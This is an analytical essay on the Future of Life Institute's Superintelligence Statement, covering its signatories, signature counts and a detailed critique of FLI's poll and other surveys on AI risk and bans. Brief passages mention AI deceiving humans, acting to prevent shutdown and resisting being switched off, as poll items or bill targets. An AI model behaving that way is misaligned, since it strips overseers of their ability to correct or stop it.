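Bannon had attacked the AI industry for months before he signed. Salon (2025) reported that on his podcast, "War Room", he called its leaders the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" and named Amodei, Musk and Altman among them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May 2026 that he had also been warning Trump's supporters for more than a year that AI could devastate jobs.

Neither Bannon nor Beck, a talk-radio host, explained his signature in FLI's press release, and neither immediately answered a request for comment from Reuters, according to Dastin (2025). Bannon's reasons have to be inferred from his earlier broadcasts. He had spoken in them of both an apocalypse and unemployment, so it is hard to say which mattered more to him in October.

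CBS News saw the two names as an attempt by FLI to appeal to Trump's political movement while the White House was trying to loosen limits on AI. How FLI approached them is not public, but it could build on an existing alliance, in which Bannon had already fought the AI companies alongside people he disagreed with about nearly everything else. Earlier in 2025, Republicans in Congress had tried to use Trump's main budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the opposition to the measure as a rare alliance of left-wing Democrats, union leaders, very religious conservatives and far-right populists, including Bannon.

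FLI kept recruiting this way after the Statement. In January 2026, about 90 people from the left and right met secretly in New Orleans (Institute for Family Studies, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, 2026). FLI published the resulting declaration in March.

### Faith leaders

FLI's work with religious leaders is much better documented, mostly by FLI itself. It runs a project on religion because, by its estimate, about 84% of people worldwide follow a traditional faith, yet AI decision-makers seldom hear from them. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* lists events since July 2024, including a workshop in Cambridge for Christians, Muslims, Jews and Hindus, a meeting of Christian and Muslim leaders in Nigeria, and a two-day consultation in Nairobi with 25 African bishops and archbishops. In October 2024, Tegmark told a forum at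 the Vatican that the Catholic Church should draw a clear line between helpful AI tools and the pursuit of a "digital god".

Two of the religious signatories had worked with FLI shortly before the launch. One was Johnnie Moore, an evangelical minister and the founder of a public relations firm, who had advised Trump during his first campaign. On 21 May 2025 he appeared with Tegmark on a panel that FLI's head of religious outreach moderated. At the same event, Moore and other evangelicals launched an open letter to Trump on AI. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* names Moore and Samuel Rodriguez as the letter's signatories and adds that FLI's representatives had passed it to journalists. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* counts about a dozen signatories.

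In their letter, the evangelicals said they wanted tools that cure diseases but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Moore used nearly the same sentence five months later in his comment on the Statement. The wording may have come from FLI, whose standard argument contrasts useful tools with uncontrollable machines, or Moore may simply have liked the line.

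The letter was much milder than the Statement. It asked Trump to consider an ethical council and assured him that America had to win the AI race, though not "at any cost". By October Moore was calling the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. He could still support a race to build better tools, but no longer one to build superintelligence.

The other was Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Pope on AI. On 12 September 2025 he led a working group at the Vatican with Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Tegmark. The group's appeal to Pope Leo XIV included a call to prohibit superintelligence, so when FLI published the Statement 40 days later, these five men were supporting a demand they had already discussed together.

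Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also signed. He hoped that AI would relieve suffering and feared a race without "clear and morally informed parameters". Scientific consensus alone would not satisfy him on that point, because scientists have no special authority over morals.

This outreach has continued. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Brian Boyd, FLI's faith liaison in the United States, and the Institute for Security and Technology is preparing teaching materials on AI for religious communities with FLI's support.

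FLI clearly put money and staff into finding religious allies, so the coalition did not form spontaneously. But religious leaders already had their own worries about AI. In January 2025, the Vatican published a long document on AI that warned that substituting a human artefact for God is idolatry, as Perrigo noted. Pope Leo then spoke of defending "human dignity, justice and labor" within weeks of his election. FLI gave religious leaders a way to express their worries together with scientists.

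### What the signatories feared

Hardin's press release contains comments from eleven signatories outside FLI. Only Russell and Beall use the word "extinction", and they attribute the warning to the developers and to AI researchers respectively. Five talk about control (Fry, Moore, Kim, Harari and Jon Wolfsthal). Nobody mentions jobs directly, though Harry comes close when he says that AI should not replace humanity. FLI chose which comments to publish, so they are not a fair sample of all the signatories' views. But FLI could easily have filled the release with predictions of extinction, and it preferred a gentler selection.

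These fears overlap. A company that loses control of a superintelligence might cause extinction, and one that keeps control might put millions of people out of work and become enormously powerful. A ban would prevent both. If a safe superintelligence became possible, signatories who only fear losing control could drop their objection, but those who think such a machine offends human dignity would still object.

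The signatories disagree about whether to build superintelligence at all. Bengio wants to find out how to proceed safely. Harari thinks superintelligence would probably "break the very operating system of human civilization" and calls it completely unnecessary, and Fry also sees no need for it. The statement's conditional wording lets all of them sign, since someone who never wants superintelligence can expect the conditions to remain unmet.

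Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, cared about the second condition too. He recalled colleagues there saying they had to "sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and not let them build it. He signed the Statement because he thought it was basically common sense.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the new allies in FLI's later coalition do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Aguirre saw the campaign differently, telling TIME that "the beliefs are already there" and that people lacked the freedom to say them out loud. He may be right that many people privately opposed superintelligence, but the comments suggest they held several different beliefs.

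### Inside the laboratories

At the launch, TIME found one current OpenAI employee on the list, Leo Gao, a member of its technical staff. Altman has called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company", so Gao was supporting a ban on his employer's central project. By the end of October, FLI reported that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed, but it did not say how many.

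Even a few such names are useful evidence, because Gao knows the technology well and had more to lose by signing than a retired admiral or a film star. But these companies employ thousands of people, and one employee's signature is no evidence of what most of the others think. A missing signature isn't good evidence either, because an employee may stay off a public list for fear of upsetting a manager.

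FLI also named two "AI company executives" among the signatories, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang. Mostaque had left Stability AI in 2024. FLI's newsletter does not give Zhang's company, but the chief executive of Zhipu, one of China's leading AI laboratories, is called Zhang Peng. If he is the signatory, the head of at least one major developer signed.

### The missing chief executives

The heads of the leading American laboratories, including Altman, Amodei, Musk and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, did not sign, as Harrison Dupré noted in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed*, which described Altman's silence as particularly striking. Hassabis of Google DeepMind isn't among the signatories FLI advertised either. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement, and Musk had signed the pause letter.

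None of them gave a reason in the launch coverage. Tegmark told CBS News that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign. He said he sympathised with them, because they were "stuck in this race to the bottom" and felt irresistible pressure not to let a competitor overtake them. He therefore wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in.

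Tegmark's account is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain their absence. The Statement does not ask any company to slow down alone. A chief executive who dislikes the race could sign it, keep building for now, and hope for a law that would bind everyone. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* makes this case against Musk, Hassabis and Amodei. All three have said they would slow down if they could, or at least that they wish they had more time. The essay argues that these remarks differ little from the Statement, and calls their insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief".

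Someone can want more time to make superintelligence safe without wanting the government to prohibit it or the public to have a veto. In July 2026, Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). FLI, by contrast, wanted the law to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions were met.

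Signing would have been even stranger for Altman, because he would have been asking the state to forbid what OpenAI says it exists to build.

### Sceptics and the White House

David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, unsurprisingly did not sign. A week earlier he had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about the risks of AI, according to Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI. Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House's science and technology office, had recently dismissed talk of existential risk. The White House was therefore criticizing Anthropic for worrying too much about AI while FLI's supporters were wondering why Anthropic's chief executive hadn't signed.

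Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz thought this was unfair, since the text concerns only superintelligence, and Krishnan does not expect even AGI soon.

Krishnan was agreeing with Dean Ball, who gave the fullest explanation for not signing. Ball thought the Statement silly and counterproductive. He argued that turning it into an actual policy would produce something that "would not feel nice to sign", such as a global body with almost unchecked power. He preferred practical, incremental work on AI policy. Ball does care about the risks. Mowshowitz disagreed with nearly all of his argument but called him a "worthy opponent".

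Some experts had a simpler reason not to sign, because the Statement presupposes that superintelligence is possible and close enough to be worth banning. Harrison Dupré pointed out that some researchers doubt that it is possible or think it is a long way off. Yann LeCun, who had declined to sign the extinction statement, is absent from FLI's lists of notable signatories. Harrison Dupré also noted that FLI left out the harm that chatbots and image generators already do, including misinformation, non-consensual pornography and mental health crises. Gebru and the other critics of the pause letter had made a similar complaint in 2023. Someone who shares it might see the Statement as a distraction, although a ban on superintelligence would not prevent anyone from regulating chatbots.

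### How many people signed?

Early press reports differ on the number of signatories because it rose quickly. FLI collected the first names before the release, then opened the Statement to anyone with an email address.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, at launch | more than 700 | TIME, CyberScoop |
| 22 October, in a morning report | more than 1,000 | Nolan |
| 22 October, later that day | more than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
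| Soon after the launch | 32,214 | Mowshowitz |
| Late October | more than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| End of October | almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Undated | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute |
| 24 March 2026 or later | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute |

At the end of October, FLI's headline slightly overstated the count, giving "over 65,000" where the text underneath said "almost 65,000". The two later totals, 71,390 and 134,015, almost certainly come from different times. The first is only slightly above the end-of-October count, so it probably dates from soon afterwards. The second appears in a list of FLI's open letters that also includes a declaration dated 24 March 2026, so the list is no older than that. The best recent figure is therefore 134,015, roughly four times the total for the pause letter. About half of those people signed in the first ten days.

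The total of 71,390 includes 5,000 signatures from Ekō, an online petition organisation that hosted its own copy of the text. Plex, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed on the day of the launch that Ekō seemed to check its signers less and that FLI appeared to add them to its total. If so, someone who signed on both sites might count twice. Even if every Ekō signature were a duplicate, more than 66,000 would remain.

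FLI tightened its checks on names after the prank signatures of 2023. It now confirms each email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review every name before publishing it. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration. These checks make a fake signature in the name of someone like Xi Jinping unlikely, but they cannot establish that an unknown signer is an expert or stop a determined person with two email addresses from signing twice.

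Even an accurate count of signatures would not measure public opinion. People who disagreed with the Statement had no way to record that, and nobody knows how many read it and decided not to sign. The total also depends on publicity, since a celebrity's post or an email to a large mailing list can add thousands of names in an afternoon without changing anyone's mind. Even if all 134,015 signers were American adults, they would make up only about one in 2,000 adults in the country.

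The total shows that tens of thousands of people cared enough to fill in a form, which takes more effort than answering a pollster's question. To find out how many others agree with them, FLI needed a sample that was not self-selected.

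## What did FLI's poll measure?

Bryson Gillette, an American public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 US adults for FLI from 29 September to 5 October 2025. FLI published a summary on 19 October, three days before it released the Statement. The firm asked people what they knew about AI, what they hoped and feared about it, and how they thought companies should develop it. It did not ask whether they agreed with the Statement.

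### The sample and its margin of error

Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through an online panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. It weighted their answers, counting some more than others, so that the sample resembled the adult population. The firm gave a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points at the 95% confidence level.

Pollsters usually calculate this margin as 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the sample size. For 2,000 people it comes to 2.19 points. If a pollster drew a hundred random samples of that size, about 95 would give a result within 2.2 points of the result from polling the whole population. The formula assumes that every adult was equally likely to be sampled and that every answer counts equally.

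Bryson Gillette weighted the poll's answers, so some counted more than others. A few people with large weights can move a result, which makes a weighted sample less precise than an unweighted one of the same size. Statisticians call this loss of precision the design effect and multiply the margin of error by its square root. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 adults, which raised its margin from about 2.7 points to 3.48. The same design effect would give FLI's poll a margin of about 2.8 points. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a later survey of 1,004 likely voters, has a margin of 4.7 points, compared with 3.1 under the simple formula. If the October poll's margin had increased by the same proportion, it should have been about 3.3 points.

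The other assumption is harder to defend. Bryson Gillette wrote that "all respondents were randomly selected", but it did not say what list they were selected from, name the panel, or say how many people came from it. A random selection from a panel of volunteers is a random sample only of those volunteers. According to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), guidance from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, the margin of error does not apply to opt-in online surveys. The 2.2-point margin would be meaningful if the panel had recruited its members by random invitation, but most online panels don't recruit that way.

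Volunteer panels also attract people who click through surveys for the money and, more recently, AI programs posing as people. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, cited researchers who tested several panels and found signs of AI bots in 6% to almost 20% of cases, and in 41% on one panel. FLI accounted for attention checks when weighting its 2026 survey, but Bryson Gillette's note on its 2025 methods mentions none.

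### What respondents read before they answered

Bryson Gillette gave respondents its description of "Superhuman AI" before asking about the benefits and risks, because few people have a settled opinion about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Besides the definition and the list of six abilities, respondents read that Meta, OpenAI and others intended to build it. They also read that many AI researchers believe that once AI matches human experts, the step to superhuman AI could come quickly, "potentially within months or even weeks", because the systems could speed up their own improvement. The description ended with a controversy between proponents, who expect "enormous benefits", and critics, who warn of "extreme risks".

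The ending is fair to both sides, but the forecast is one-sided. Many researchers doubt that such a rapid jump will happen, and the question didn't mention their view. Anyone who thinks society might have only weeks to react has a good reason to want AI development slowed or stopped beforehand. But the forecast seems to have convinced few people, since Bryson Gillette found that few respondents expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. The forecast may still have made respondents uneasy, and the only way to find out how much it affected their answers would be to run the survey again without it.

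An earlier example gives a rough idea of how much wording can change such answers. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities adapted a YouGov question about pausing some kinds of AI development. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter, whereas one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000, and it added that others disagreed. It estimated support at 51%, compared with YouGov's 58% to 61%. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, since YouGov also tried a version with an opposing view and still found 60% support.

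### The main results

Bryson Gillette sorted people into three groups by how they thought companies should develop superhuman AI. It classed 64% as "not bought in", 16% as "ambiguous" and 16% as "bought in". Transformer and FLI gave figures for some of the answers within those groups, and the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of adults | Group |
|---|---|---|
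| Never develop it | 30% | not bought in |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% | not bought in |
| An ambiguous position | 16% | ambiguous |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% | bought in |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | bought in |
| None of these, probably "not sure" | about 4% | none |

People were almost as wary of expert-level AI, which would only match skilled professionals. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% would never develop it and 40% would wait for proof of safety, a total of 57%. On this evidence, more than half of Americans wanted to restrict expert-level AI, which the Statement does not seek to prohibit.

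The firm also asked people to rate several approaches to advanced AI, one at a time. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support, and about as many people wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. 12% opposed strong regulation. Democrats and Republicans both preferred heavily regulated development to every other approach.

Sixty-four percent of respondents supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. It is a coincidence that this matches the 64% who were not bought in. The pause question covered advanced AI in general, and respondents could support a pause while also supporting other approaches.

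### Tegmark's 95%

Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." Bryson Gillette's report gives no result for a question about a race. Tegmark evidently got the 95% by subtracting from 100% the 5% who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

The remaining 95% includes the 64% who were not convinced, the 16% whose answers were ambiguous, the about 4% who were probably undecided, and the roughly 11% who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. The last group is especially awkward for Tegmark, because he calls the normal business of the leading AI companies a race.

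Most readers will understand his sentence to mean that 95% are against a race. It is defensible if taken very literally, since someone who is undecided about a race doesn't want one. Only 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so the same subtraction could give the other side the headline "70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban on superintelligence". FLI could rightly object that almost half of this 70% wanted to wait until safety was confirmed.

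Tegmark put it better on Glenn Beck's programme, where he said, "Less than 5% of Americans actually want a race to superintelligence," according to Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025). He was describing only the people who want to go fast and made no claim about what everyone else thinks, although FLI's figure was 5%, not less.

Hardin stretched the meaning of the 5% in another way in the press release, where he wrote that only 5% "support the current status quo of unregulated development". But Bryson Gillette described its whole bought-in group as accepting continued development "under current conditions". By the pollster's account, support for the status quo was therefore 16%, about three times as high. Nolan repeated both the 5% and Tegmark's 95% in *Fortune* on launch day without explaining the answers behind them. Aguirre went further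 in the press release, complaining that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their work was OK and adding, "We did", although FLI had asked 2,000 Americans.

### From "never" to "until it is safe"

Hardin also wrote that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". This is roughly right about the present, since everyone in that group opposed developing it before somebody had confirmed its safety. But nearly half of them had said "never", so the sentence misstates what they would want afterwards. It also replaces a general confirmation of safety with "scientific agreement", which is the Statement's condition. The list of highlights in FLI's summary of 19 October was more accurate, because it added "or should never be developed".

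This is a strange mistake for an advocate to make, because it understates public opposition, though it also makes the poll match the Statement more closely. Only the 34% chose something close to a conditional prohibition. The 30% who chose "never" would presumably support a ban today, but if they didn't change their minds, support for lifting it could not rise above 70%. FLI has not said whether 70% would count as strong public buy-in.

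Mowshowitz told his readers that the polling showed 64% agreement with the Statement itself, a stronger claim than the press release made. The 64% had answered a different question, though many of them might well have signed the Statement.

### Do people who know more worry more?

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew. It gave them a list of 16 abilities, such as recommending films, translating correctly and feeling genuine emotions, and asked which of them AI already had. It then divided the sample by score:

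| Correct answers | Share of sample | Not bought in on superhuman AI | Bought in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 16 | 24% | 72% | 13% |
| 8 to 11 | 61% | 64% | 15% |
| 0 to 7 | 15% | 49% | 23% |

The lowest group has only about 300 people, so its margin of error is nearly six points even by the simple formula. Still, the 23-point gap between the highest and lowest groups is far too large to be due to chance.

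FLI concluded that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. That would be strong evidence against blaming public fear on ignorance, but the design of the knowledge test makes it hard to be sure. The abilities it counted as real included deceiving humans and acting to prevent a shutdown, and fewer than half of respondents got either right. A person who already believes that AI is dangerous will tend to answer both correctly. A careless respondent who clicks at random will get a low score and will also scatter answers across the "bought in" options. Either effect would produce some of the pattern in the table even if knowledge didn't influence anyone's opinion.

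Age may also be a factor. Almost half of the high scorers were 55 or older, and those who were unconvinced also tended to be older than average.

The pattern also disappears when people rate their own knowledge. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, compared with 39% of people with low test scores. Support among daily users of AI was also 39%. Some of these people may overrate themselves, and some work in technology and stand to gain from it. Others may know things that a list of 16 abilities doesn't cover. Bryson Gillette reported both patterns in its executive summary, but FLI's summary includes only the one that supports FLI's case.

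### Conflicting answers

Some respondents supported approaches that are hard to combine. Since 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% an immediate pause, at least 37% must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development later, which is consistent. The answers from respondents who worked in AI or machine learning are harder to explain. Among them, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

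Regulating AI "like software" came third among all respondents, ahead of the pause, even though most software companies release a product first and fix it later, the opposite of how drug regulation works. People often agree with any reasonable-sounding proposal when they see it on its own. The question about how to develop superhuman AI is better evidence because respondents had to choose one position over the others.

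Majorities also thought that the benefits of superhuman AI were good reasons to develop it: solving major scientific challenges (67%), creating abundance (66%), and competing with other countries (59%). The most widely accepted reasons against developing it, human extinction and AI that nobody can control, had about as much support, at 66% each.

This is consistent with the 64%, since people can see good reasons to develop a technology and still want proof that it is safe first. People also seem to have felt the risks more strongly. Transformer reported that a majority called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to develop superhuman AI. For expert-level AI, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, far more than accepted any of the reasons against it. Most people still wanted it either proven safe first or not developed at all.

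Strangely, 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have thought extinction too far-fetched to count. Others probably misread the double negative and chose "bad" because extinction would be bad. If so, the poll understated how many people took the risk seriously.

The report also contains slips that suggest haste. Its executive summary puts the share who were bought in on expert-level AI at "just under 1-in-10", but its tables give 17%.

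### How wrong would the poll have to be?

FLI campaigns for a ban and paid for the survey, so it had an obvious interest in a result like this one. It could choose the questions and decide whether to publish the answers, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have published an unfavourable result. But it released the pollster's full report, including the parts about the benefits of AI, which let readers check the press release and find its errors. FLI also encouraged independent researchers to run their own studies.

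The 64% figure for opposition to developing superhuman AI under current conditions would have to be at least 14 points too high for there to be no majority. An error that large would be more than four times a 3.3-point margin of error. Rethink Priorities' and YouGov's results differed by ten points at most, and subtracting ten points still leaves 54%. Careless respondents probably didn't create the majority either, because random clicks spread across all the answers and would tend to shrink it. Bots that give consistent answers could have pushed the result either way, but to account for 14 points they would have to be numerous and biased in the same direction.

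Other polls point in the same direction. In the summer of 2025, 67% of Americans favoured a temporary pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). Bryson Gillette polled on the subject again in September 2026, using a much simpler question and a short definition of superintelligent AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% of the 1,000 registered voters polled opposed companies building it.

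The poll is also good evidence that very few Americans wanted development at top speed. The 5% who chose that answer amount to about 100 people. If a tenth of the sample had clicked at random among five answers, around 40 of those 100 would have chosen it by accident, and the real share would be nearer 3%. The poll is good evidence of a broad wish for regulation too, given how few people opposed it, but it is a poor guide to which kind of regulation people would choose.

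The 30% figure for "never" is less certain. People who have just read about extreme risks may say "never" when they mean "not for a long time", and different answer options could easily have moved some of them into the group that wanted proof first. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans in September 2026 wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

FLI eventually asked likely voters, in a February 2026 survey, how far they agreed with the Statement's demand, in almost the same words. 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. The 69% total for agreement is probably somewhat high, because respondents had already compared several pairs of arguments about AI and agree-or-disagree questions tend to attract agreement. The demand was also less popular than the other four principles in the same part of the survey. More than 60% strongly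 agreed with each of those, which included a reliable way to switch off powerful AI.

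## Do other surveys find the same opposition?

Pollsters not involved in FLI's campaign have also found that people are wary of fast AI development. It is less clear how many people support a ban, because few of these pollsters have asked about one and the answers depend heavily on which other options the poll offers.

### Is AI moving too fast?

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. AP-NORC draws its samples from a randomly recruited panel, so its 2.9-point margin of error is a more reliable measure of sampling error than the 2.2-point margin that Bryson Gillette gave for FLI's poll.

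Other organisations have asked nearly the same question. The Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, asked one in 2023, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February 2026, and Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, questioned 6,594 people online in March.

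| Pollster | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute | 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research | March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | hardly any |

The reported share who say "too fast" has risen by 15 points since 2023, but part of that rise comes from how pollsters treat people without an opinion. Eileen Yam, who studies public attitudes to science at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of people say they are not sure on some AI questions when they have that option. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three substantive answers. Among those who gave an opinion, 60% said "too fast" in 2023, compared with 65% for AP-NORC, 67% for Blue Rose and 75% for Pew in 2026. Opinion has probably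 moved, but perhaps by only five points.

Pew Research Center has a better measure of change, because it has asked another question regularly since 2021. Its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the 2022 survey, and many more people learned of it over the following months. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, and was 52% in June 2026.

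Some negative views of AI have recently become more common. Nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

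The contrast with the years before ChatGPT is sharper. In a 2018 survey listed by the research group AI Impacts, 41% of Americans supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Respondents did not see the failure of critical AI systems as a priority. In the 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

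None of this is directly about superintelligence. Someone who says that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of a nearby data centre or a chatbot that has replaced the staff at the bank.

### What happens when pollsters mention a ban

Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”* (2023) described a poll of Americans on superintelligence two years before FLI's. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported on a poll, also predating FLI's, in which 63% agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. The 63% is close to the 64% in FLI's poll who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, but the questions differed too much to conclude that opinion stayed the same.

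In September 2026, Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. It found 68% in favour and 25% against, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI, so some of those in favour may have wanted only the pause. The sponsors also targeted systems that can resist being shut down, which sounds more frightening than AI that outperforms people. The poll is still good evidence that the word "ban" doesn't put most voters off.

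The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran the most informative test in June 2026, when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from volunteer online panels and set the same ban against different alternatives. AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) explains that the institute wants public oversight of AI because it fears catastrophe from superintelligence. Its sister organisation lobbies for this oversight. The table adds the results from AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) to those of the other two polls.

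| Poll | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll in PC Gamer | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% | 16% |
| Data for Progress | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, instead of having no regulation | 63% | 17% |
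| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, instead of mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | 66% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when voters could choose strict standards instead. There was a smaller drop when AIPI asked about banning local data centres. A ban had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no rules for AI, but 38% when the alternative was data centres with safeguards. AIPI concluded that people were rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for a prohibition. The figures support this conclusion, though it also suits AIPI, which campaigns for oversight.

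However, they don't show that voters reject the Statement. AIPI's ban would have stopped any model more powerful than the current ones, whereas the Statement applies only to superintelligence. The standards that AIPI offered as an alternative also required companies to keep AI from evading human control. Since 82% of the same voters did not want AI smarter than humans until companies could control it, at least 48% of the sample must have held that view and also preferred standards to AIPI's ban. These people wanted ordinary AI regulated and smarter-than-human AI postponed, which is a consistent position and close to what several signatories of the Statement want.

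The 82% still does not measure support for the Statement. It comes from an agree-or-disagree question, so it is probably somewhat high. The question was also about what companies should do, not what the law should forbid, and a company could meet the question's condition with a convincing demonstration, without scientific consensus or public approval.

In September 2026, a university pollster with no policy to promote asked the question closest to the Statement's demand. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety, and 47% chose to slow down. More than three-quarters therefore wanted development to slow or stop, but most of them chose slowing. CBS News found the same preference that month. Here too, "powerful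 AI" covers far more than superintelligence, and someone who would only slow down AI in general might well prohibit superintelligence. No pollster without a stake in the matter appears to have asked the public about the Statement's narrower demand alongside a realistic alternative.

### Costs and competition with China

Some pollsters have asked whether people would still favour safety if it slowed AI development. When Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% said yes. Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, found that 80% would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the former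 Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States competitive in technology. The group had little reason to want a result in favour of slower development, which makes this one more credible than a similar finding from FLI.

The prospect of China getting ahead doesn't seem to turn many voters against caution. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Slightly fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll considered competition with China a high priority for the government's AI policy, far fewer than wanted human control. In an older AIPI poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful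 AI system, and 23% wanted it to build one as fast as possible to beat China, TIME reported.

These questions are somewhat lopsided, because few people will say they oppose a "careful approach". None of them tested whether voters would still want an American ban on superintelligence if they expected China to build it anyway. The 50% in AIPI's older poll wanted to stop everyone, and some of them might prefer to race if that proved impossible.

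The answers a poll offers can matter more than any mention of drawbacks. In a Public First poll collected by AI Impacts, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 11% to accelerate it and 39% to continue at about the same pace. AIPI found in 2023 that 72% preferred slowing down and 8% speeding up. People without strong feelings can choose "about the same" if the pollster offers it. Otherwise they have to lean one way, and most people lean towards caution.

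### Fear of extinction and what voters care about

Estimates of how many Americans fear that AI could end humanity vary even more. Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though it polled just after public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the number a little. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a lower figure in the same month, probably from the Politico poll described in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled by The Argument, an American magazine, thought AI was *likely* to cause human extinction.

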